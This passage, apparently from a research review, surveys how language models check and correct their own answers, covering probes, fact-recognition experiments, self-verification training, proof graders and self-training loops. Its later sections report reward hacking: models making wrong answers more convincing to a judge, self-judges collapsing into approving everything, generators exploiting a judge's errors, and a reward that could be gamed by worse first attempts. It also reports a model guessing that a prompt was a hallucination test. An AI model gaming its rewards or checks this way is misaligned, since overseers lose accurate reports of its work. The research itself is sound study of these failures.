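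In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a signal could improve answers. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. But using the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for majority voting. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than random choice.

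Most of that high AUROC therefore probably came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The researchers trained the probe on one solution to each of 100 problems, so its training data, unlike that of the probe used by Gekhman and colleagues, never included both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Incorrect solutions got higher error scores on average than correct solutions to the same problem, but the difference was too small to make the probe good at selecting correct solutions.

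Yuan and colleagues also intervened while the model was writing, removing the part of its activations that the probe associated with errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest intervention lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects how well the reasoning is going but doesn't control it.

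Nwadike and colleagues reached a similar result with a tiny model of 3 million parameters that they trained to solve number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can still do so after multiplying 10 by 50, because 500 − 75 = 425, but if it multiplies 6 by 75, it has to undo that step. A program can determine exactly whether a solution is still possible after each step. Near the end of a puzzle, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right.

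The researchers then used three methods to find the direction associated with correct reasoning, and pushed the activations in that direction. The most favourable of their attention-head tests corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Pushing more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more positive result, with an effect of at least 4 percentage points in all six models tested on questions that invite common misconceptions. It graded answers by the words they shared with lists of right and wrong answers, so changes in wording could explain some of the effect.

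A model may also detect a planted error without acting on it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced an earlier result in a multi-step arithmetic problem with a wrong one. Their probes detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 but were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. This may mean that the models did not use the signal to recover, since one might expect it to be stronger when they did. That inference is uncertain because the probes' scores may have been so high for all the altered problems that there was little variation to compare.

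These experiments are a demanding test, because a model can recognise an error without being able to fix it. Even when Yuan and colleagues used the answer key to choose which solutions the model should revise, accuracy rose by only one point. A fairer test of whether a model uses the signal is to change the signal and see whether the model gives a different verdict or declines to answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closer to this test. The researchers changed activations related to confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which could either choose an answer or abstain. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that an internal signal affects whether the model answers. But they had defined high confidence as a large difference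 between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the change may have partly affected the choice to abstain directly. Confidence is also different from correctness, and this signal would not lead a model to abstain when it is confident in a misconception.

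## Training experiments on how the gap arises for facts

Most of the experiments on facts so far tested finished models, whose training text is largely secret. If a model can't name the maker of a bus, outsiders can't tell how often the fact appeared in its training text, if at all. To find out how a gap between recognising and producing a fact arises, an experimenter has to control the training text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre did this in *The Future of Facts* by training models on fictional facts, which the models could not have learned before.

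### Teaching models imaginary facts

The researchers had a language model write 150 of these facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias), and word each fact in ten different ways, for a total of 1,500 sentences. One fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The names are so odd that a model has almost no chance of guessing one, and a program can grade an answer by searching it for the right name.

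The researchers trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Phi-4. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and all had already learned to follow instructions. The training had three phases:

1. In the acquisition phase, the models read the 1,500 sentences repeatedly.
2. In the continual learning phase, they read about 1,000 unrelated sentences about the real world, and the researchers measured how much they forgot.
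3. In the updating phase, they read sentences that gave new answers to questions they had already learned to answer.

The researchers tested production by asking what cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They tested recognition by supplying the answer "Hoibalbali" and asking once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would score 50%. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether the model had begun accepting the new name regardless of the question. Performance on these control questions hardly changed during training.

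Despite the controls, a model could pass by noticing only that two strange names often appear together, because the false statements paired an invented drug with a real disease. The researchers avoided pairing the drug with another invented disease because nothing would make such a statement definitely false.

### Recognised first, forgotten last

Recognition improved before production in nearly every category and model. Production caught up with more exposure, so the gap existed only for facts that had appeared in training often enough for a model to recognise them but not often enough for it to produce them.

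Forgetting ran in the opposite order. As the models read unrelated sentences, they became worse at predicting the original ones, and their ability to produce the invented answers fell at the same pace. Recognition fell less and levelled off well after production had collapsed, even though the models were still getting worse at predicting the original sentences.

The form of the question may contribute to this order. The models saw the invented facts only as statements and never practised answering questions about them. A recognition question contains both names that appeared together in those statements, while a production question contains only one.

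Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* how much a model's recall of a fact can depend on the form of the request. They first taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw each capital in five forms, including questions and commands, and the other saw only statements. Both then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements. Both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

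Four times as much training on the new capitals didn't help the second copy, but it had learned them. Its success rate rose from zero to 96.3% when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement form produces. So a model may fail to produce a fact because it hasn't learned to respond to that kind of request. This probably explains less of the gap that Davidson and colleagues found, since their models had practised answering many other questions during instruction training.

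Davidson and colleagues also point out that they added the facts after the models' main training, in short sentences that are cleaner than ordinary text. They expect the effects to be at least as large with natural text, but nobody has yet tested this directly by controlling a model's exposure throughout pretraining.

### Outdated answers that models still confirm

After the updating phase, the models produced the new answer when asked an open question. But when the researchers asked whether a proposed answer was correct, the models often confirmed both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. A developer who checked only open questions would conclude that the update had worked, even though the model might still confirm the old answer when a user asked about it.

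For some of these facts, confirming both answers isn't clearly a mistake. Two drugs can cure the same disease, and a sentence that names the new one doesn't imply that the old one has stopped working. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes training texts that rule out the old answer. One model writes an article that presents the new answer as current, invents a cause for the change and explicitly replaces the old answer. Another model then checks that the article describes the old answer as incorrect or outdated. If models confirm both answers because their training texts didn't indicate that the old one was wrong, articles like these should reduce the problem.

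Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat recognition and production as distinct capabilities, but leave open what happens inside the model. One simple possibility would explain all three findings without two separate stores of knowledge. Suppose the model links each question to possible answers with varying strength. It confirms any answer with a link above 0.3, but produces only the answer with the strongest link, and only if that link is above 0.6. The strengths in this table are made up.

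| Stage | Link to old answer | Link to new answer | Model produces | Model confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a few exposures | 0.4 | 0 | Neither | Old answer |
| After many exposures | 0.9 | 0 | Old answer | Old answer |
| After unrelated training | 0.4 | 0 | Neither | Old answer |
| After an update | 0.5 | 0.9 | New answer | Both answers |

On this account, answers compete when the model has to produce one, but not when it judges each one separately. An update can therefore lead the model to produce the new answer without weakening the old one enough for the model to reject it.

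Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of the most popular songs in the United States. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether a song held a given rank in a given week. When a question named the wrong song, that song was either picked at random from the top ten or had held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later.

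Both models were worse at rejecting songs from neighbouring weeks than random songs. The odds of rejecting a neighbouring song were about 0.58 times the odds for a random one with GPT 5.4, and 0.63 times with Gemini. A model that rejected 80% of the random songs would reject about 70% of the neighbouring ones. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks and faded by the fifth week.

This is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than the controlled experiment provides. Outdated answers should come from earlier weeks, but Gemini confused the target week with later weeks about as much as with earlier ones. It may have mixed up similar facts with nearby dates. GPT 5.4 was more prone to accept songs from earlier weeks, which fits outdated knowledge better.

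### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers can't count how often a real fact appeared in the training data of GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3, but they can choose facts that the press covers to different degrees. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024. Closing values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, get wide coverage. Scores of NBA basketball games get less, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery get very little after the draw. To make wrong answers, the researchers shifted the index by up to 2%, changed the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, or altered two of the five main lottery numbers.

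The results resembled the stages in the controlled experiment. Models did well at both tasks on the best-covered facts, and the gap was clearest at intermediate coverage. None of the Gemini models could produce more than a few of the lottery numbers from before 2010.

The production scores also depend on how often a model declined to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often when the facts were more obscure, while two smaller Gemini models never declined. No model declined to judge a proposed answer. A model therefore scores nothing when it declines to produce an answer, but its verdict on a proposed answer can be right by luck.

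Some verdicts may reflect guesses about the test. In one reply about lottery numbers from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the numbers were probably right because statements in prompts like this often match the historical record. In another, it reasoned that the numbers were probably fabricated to test it for hallucinations. Davidson and colleagues list such guessing as a problem in interpreting results from the most capable models.

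### Settling a dispute about a basketball score

To show what the gap could mean for users, Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and that Alice is right. For such games, as the opening section noted, GPT 5.4 produces the right score half the time, accepts 80% of right scores and rejects 88% of wrong ones. If Alice and Bob ask about each of their scores separately, there are four possible outcomes:

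- The model supports only Alice: 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4%.
- The model supports only Bob: 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%.
- The model accepts both scores: 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6%, or about 10%.
- The model rejects both scores: 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6%.

So when the model supports exactly one of them, it supports Alice about 97% of the time. But multiplying the rates assumes that the model's verdicts on Alice's and Bob's scores are independent, which is unlikely if the model remembers some games much better than others.

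Suppose the model judges perfectly on half of the games, and on the other half accepts 60% of right scores and 24% of wrong ones. Overall, it still accepts 80% of right scores and rejects 88% of wrong ones. If the two verdicts are independent within each half, the model supports only Alice in 72.8% of disputes and only Bob in 4.8%, which is twice Bob's previous share. However the two verdicts are related, Alice's share must lie between 68% and 80%, and Bob's can't exceed 12%. Asking for verdicts therefore still helps Alice, provided that Bob's mistake is no more convincing than the random changes the researchers made.

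The dispute may continue if Alice and Bob consult different models. For 37.1% of the games, exactly one of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash produced the right score, usually Gemini. When the researchers proposed the right score, the models disagreed on 22.2% of the games, and GPT 5.4 was right about a third of the time. Both models accepted the same wrong score for 17.2% of the games, 2.28 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may arise because both models know little about the same obscure games.

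### More reasoning and smaller models

Davidson and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning effort from low to medium. The table gives the average results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with low effort before each arrow and medium after it. The last column uses the rescaled verdict score from the opening section, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect judge.

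| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Rescaled verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% | 46 → 51 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% | 25 → 34 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% | −22 → −14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% | 65 → 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% | 64 → 67 |
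| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% | 34 → 26 |

None of the models produced more right answers with more reasoning. The extra reasoning made the OpenAI models more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. It had a small effect on the two larger Gemini models and made the smallest Gemini model less likely to accept answers.

Within each family, the smaller models seldom produced a right answer that the largest one had missed. Developers often create such models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, which they measure here as balanced accuracy minus production accuracy. The gap grows from 28 points for GPT 5.4 to 39 for Nano. But Nano produced no right answers, and its balanced accuracy of 39% was worse than guessing, which would have given a gap of 50 points.

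After rescaling, however, the verdict scores of five of the six models at low effort are within five points of their production accuracy. We would expect this if each model could judge exactly the facts it could produce and guessed at the rest, so these averages give little evidence that the models recognise facts they can't produce.

An average over three kinds of fact can still hide a gap in one of them. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4's rescaled score of 68 is well above its production accuracy of 50%. But each underlying rate has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so chance could explain part of the difference.

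In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that frontier models recognise more than they can produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The models were worse at producing answers to the reversed questions, but no worse at picking them from four options. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because they would help equally in both directions.

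Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning can help a model recall facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. With reasoning turned on, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

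This doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat production scores in the table. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with medium, and a little reasoning may provide most of the benefit. The kind of fact may also matter. A model can look for a band by recalling its city, members or songs, but few related facts would lead it to an old lottery number.

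### Why an earlier experiment found no gap on trivia

Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2 base models gained less than one percentage point by filtering their own trivia answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on these facts so often that they could already generate the answers as well as they could recognize them.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. If production had caught up with recognition on most of the facts, the models should have answered most of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be right if the models had learned nearly every fact either well or not at all, since neither kind of fact would show a gap. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question, so their data could be used to check whether the models were nearly always right on some questions and nearly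 always wrong on the others.

The difference in design offers another explanation, though it is an inference and not one that Davidson and colleagues give. They showed each model the right answer and asked for a verdict. Song and colleagues had each model judge only the answers it had produced itself. Suppose there are 100 facts:

- The model always produces the right answer for 40 of them.
- It never produces the right answer for another 20, but would recognise it.
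- It knows nothing about the remaining 40.

When a test supplies the right answers, the model recognises 60 of them but can produce only 40 itself, a gap of 20 points. Filtering the model's own answers doesn't improve accuracy, because its answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. Both results would be correct, and the model would have knowledge it could use only if someone else suggested answers. This resembles the unexpressed knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe.

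The studies also used different judges. Song and colleagues used base models and measured the probability of the word "Correct", while Davidson and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and asked them to reason before giving a verdict. Measuring the probability of one word may therefore have missed some right answers that the trivia models recognised.

To test the effect of the design while holding exposure constant, researchers could stop training on invented facts when a model recognises many answers that it can't yet produce, and then have it filter its own samples. Davidson and colleagues did not evaluate methods that select among a model's samples. If filtering gained almost nothing, the difference in design would be enough to explain the conflict. If it gained a lot, exposure or the method of judging would be a more likely explanation.

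## Training models to check and correct themselves

Few of the models in the experiments so far were trained to check answers. Their weakness at checking could be a fixed limit or a result of what their developers chose to reward.

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. Training makes the attempts that scored above average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. The same method can train a model to check solutions. The model receives a problem and a proposed solution, judges whether the solution is correct, and earns the reward if its judgment agrees with the answer key.

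### Rewarding solutions or rewarding verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two rewards on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One copy of each model was rewarded only for solving mathematics problems. The other also wrote solutions but was rewarded only for judging them correctly. The researchers showed this second copy equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything earned no more reward than guessing. The table gives percentages, with solving accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

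| Model size (parameters) | Correct verdicts: before training | Correct verdicts: trained to solve | Correct verdicts: trained to verify | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training the smallest model to verify answers greatly improved its verdicts, while training it to solve problems left them almost unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, training to solve problems improved verdicts nearly as much as training to verify. Results from three model sizes can't show whether larger models would also learn to verify answers from being trained to solve problems.

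The models in the table judged solutions written by another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, so their verdicts don't measure self-verification. For the smallest model, Chen and colleagues also tracked its verdicts on its own solutions during training and found the same pattern. The scores are plain accuracies, so part of a rise could come from a model becoming more inclined to accept or reject solutions in general.

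More surprisingly, the models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. They also wrote less, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens per problem as its counterpart. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to notice when their reasoning was going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in unfinished solutions and asked the models to continue. The models trained to verify recovered more often, though planted mistakes can be much easier to catch than natural ones, as an earlier section showed. Another possible explanation is that judging a solution often requires solving the problem, so models trained to verify also get practice at solving.

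Matching the models trained to solve may also have been easy, because solving practice raised the smallest model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH only from 52.2% to 54.2%. A control that rewarded random verdicts would show how much of the improvement depends on learning to check. Both kinds of training also used the answer key, so the models did not teach themselves to verify without outside information.

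Alternating between the two rewards worked better than training on solving alone, raising average accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. Combining both rewards in every training step helped only the smallest model and lowered the largest one's accuracy by 1.7 points. The better verdicts also helped somewhat after training. Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote on MATH raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% for the copy trained to verify, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% for the copy trained to solve.

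### Learning to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers by training it to imitate examples of successful corrections. Before this training, the model's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when a prompt asked it to revise its answers. After the best version of the training, revision raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

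Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why training on examples of corrections does little to teach models to correct themselves. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but a model makes different mistakes after training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, models learned to leave their answers unchanged. After the researchers added examples in which a right answer stays right, one model's revisions no longer changed whether any answer was correct.

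Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same reluctance to revise, because a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to earn more by revising better.
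2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant.

If α is 2, a model that corrects a wrong answer receives a total reward of 3, one that gives the right answer twice receives 2, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one receives −1. A model could exploit this by giving worse first answers and then correcting them. The trained model showed little sign of doing so, since its first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

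Revision then raised accuracy to 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues report this as a gain of 15.6 points, because the effect of revision went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Most of the gain, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this on 15.8% of the problems before training and on 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though there were also fewer wrong answers to correct.

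On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, SCoRe raised the share of tasks on which Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected a wrong program from 7.9% to 15.2%. After training, revising its programs raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. A model trained by imitation repaired faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, almost as often as the SCoRe model did. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. This supports the view that a model has to practise on its own current mistakes.

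SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. It used models that Google has long since replaced and trained them to revise an answer once, when prompted, whereas reasoning models check their work within one chain of thought. Later training methods reward checking more directly. Chen and colleagues rewarded verdicts, and researchers at DeepSeek rewarded checking in a harder case, where no answer key can show whether the model is right.

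### Written proofs

A proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so a program can't grade it by checking only its conclusion. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade proofs that 11 reasoning models wrote for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30% and most scored below 5%, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

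Training models on final answers seems to have caused some errors in their proofs. In one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly deduced that every even number was a solution, but put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute such errors to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

Three models also graded the proofs, using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading. The table shows some of the average scores out of 42.

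| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. This looks like poor judging rather than self-preference, since it inflated QwQ's scores just as much and graded OpenAI's models slightly more strictly than others. The newer o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts', but it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points.

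Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs and then used its grades to train a model to write them. They did this in four steps:

1. **A verifier.** Experts marked a collection of proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and give a mark, and earned 1 minus the difference between its mark and the experts'.
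2. **A check on the verifier.** A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing its faults. Experts therefore also marked the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those marks. Its opinion of each report then became part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks for the proofs stayed equally accurate.
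3. **A generator that assesses itself.** The generator writes a proof, lists the proof's problems and marks it. The proof's quality determines 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%.
4. **Automatic marking.** As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The system therefore has the verifier read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier confirm or reject the problems it reports. A proof gets the lowest mark that enough confirmed reports support, or a 1 if no reading finds a real problem. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

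The third step addresses the generator's tendency, before this training, to label its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. The next table shows the reward the generator can receive if its list of problems contains no errors, or if the meta-verifier judges that it contains none.

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
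| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for rating its attempt as flawed than for rating it as correct, but only if the verifier catches the flaws. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the generator gets 1.00 for rating it correct and 0.76 for rating it worthless. The verifier therefore has to keep improving along with the generator. In the last two rounds of training, automatic marking replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that checks found good agreement with experts.

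For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Expert graders found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

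This is strong evidence that training can produce a useful judge of proofs, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from training rather than the very large amount of computing. Huang and Yang also solved five of the six olympiad problems by prompting other models, without any such training. The Putnam problems had been public for almost a year when the model appeared, so it may have seen solutions to them.

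### Formal proof checkers

Training can avoid a fallible judge if the model writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can then check every step. Seed-Prover also solved five of the six olympiad problems in 2025 with this method, according to Shao and colleagues. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes using a proof checker to reward partial progress too, such as completing one part of a proof.

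The same approach works for software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for code that a program verifier accepts. The model's success rate on DafnyBench, a set of tasks in a programming language with a built-in verifier, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The reward also included an audit that could overrule the verifier, so even an exact checker wasn't enough by itself.

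A formal checker establishes only that a proof supports a formal statement, and that statement may not match the original question. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses majority voting to choose a candidate from the model's answers, which a Lean proof must then confirm. Of the confirmed answers, 84.5% were right. The paper attributes the errors to other parts of the system, not to Lean's logic. Accuracy still rose steadily during training, whereas two rewards based on the model's own confidence worked at first and then led to a collapse.

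These systems learn from external feedback, and the program-writing model still receives it after training, so their success is little evidence of how well models can check their work without it.

### Training repeatedly on one's own verdicts

In a self-improvement loop, a model trains on the answers it generates and then accepts as correct. Song and colleagues repeated this loop with Qwen-1.5 models on school arithmetic. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. When the model judged answers using only the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", the gain disappeared after one round.

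The models' answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models became more likely to find a right answer in a few tries but less likely to find one in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

The filtering formula from the opening section shows how this can happen. If a model learns to reproduce exactly the answers that its judge accepts, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/(1 − TNR). Suppose a model starts with 50% accuracy on each of three questions. On two of them, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. On the third, it accepts 50% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. After ten rounds, accuracy is 97% on the first two questions and 3% on the third. Average accuracy has risen to 66%, and further rounds can't take it above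 67%. On the third question, the chance of finding a right answer in ten tries has fallen from 99.9% to 29%.

Majority voting can also supply the reward, by rewarding each answer that matches the model's most common one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from the majority answer, so they correctly received no reward. This can stop being true as a model's answers become more alike. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

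### Learning to satisfy the verifier

A model trained on its own verdicts receives rewards for answers it approves, whether or not they are right. If it can't find more right answers, it can still increase its reward by making its wrong answers more convincing or by judging more leniently.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, demonstrated the first with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answered school arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and Zhou trained it using its own verdicts as rewards. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed near 20%. The original, untrained judge also accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 65% before training, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing. When Zhou used the answer key for the rewards instead, accuracy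 rose by about 3 points and approval did not become inflated.

Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers written after training. This fits the evidence in an earlier section that models share many errors.

How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. If a share p of the answers is right, the difference is

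(1 − p)(1 − TNR) − p(1 − TPR)

which can't exceed 1 − p. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the model wrote out its reasoning and was right about 84% of the time, the difference was 8.6 points. A low difference at high accuracy doesn't show that the judge is good, since even a judge that accepts everything would exceed the accuracy by only 16 points.

Zhou fixes this by making the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the proposed one. This reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%, and using these verdicts as the reward prevented the inflation. It probably worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems, far more than the generator, which had to answer without reasoning. The method should help less when the judge and generator have the same ability and share a misconception, and it doesn't directly apply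 to proofs or essays, which have no single answer to match.

A model can also earn more by becoming a more lenient judge, if it is both generator and judge and training changes both. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a fixed number of bullet points and a forbidden word. The model judged its own replies against a checklist and earned a reward for each item it approved. After 400 steps, its score on IFEval, a test that a program can grade, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The judge ends up approving almost everything, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

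Also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too much reduced the problem. Training on checklists with a separate judge raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points, but the generator can still learn to exploit a separate judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a strong judge agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time on medical and science tasks. During training, however, the panel rejected 15–28% of the points that the judge had newly begun to credit.

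Outside information can prevent a collapse if it comes often enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which a perfectly accurate judge sometimes replaced one that made systematic errors. Using the accurate judge every second step prevented collapse, while using it less often only slowed the collapse. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which labels for 20% of the problems were enough when researchers chose them carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

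### Whether trained checking carries over to other tasks

The experiments above show transfer only between similar tasks. They do not show that a model trained to check mathematics can also check legal or medical answers. Chen and colleagues' models learned from their own solutions and could then judge another model's, but both sets of solutions were mathematical. Chen and colleagues leave other domains, and models above 7 billion parameters, as open questions. SCoRe's programming model trained on one collection of short programs and improved on another.

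The model in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* improved on three sets of verification tasks it had not been trained on, including one in an unfamiliar proof language. The paper suggests that the model learned a general way of working with a verifier. That skill could be useful wherever a program can report errors, but it isn't the same as finding errors unaided.

Outcome rewards can also fail to teach caution in a related domain. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Gangwani and Bansal found that rewarding a model for right answers on logic problems made it slightly worse at recognising questions whose answer is "unknown".

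Dash and colleagues' results show that checkable instructions can support this kind of training too, but they trained and tested their model on the same type of task. To test transfer directly, researchers could train a model to verify mathematics and then measure its balanced accuracy in judging its own answers about history or law. The model might carry over the habit of checking each claim separately, but training on mathematics can't teach it the facts it lacks in those subjects.
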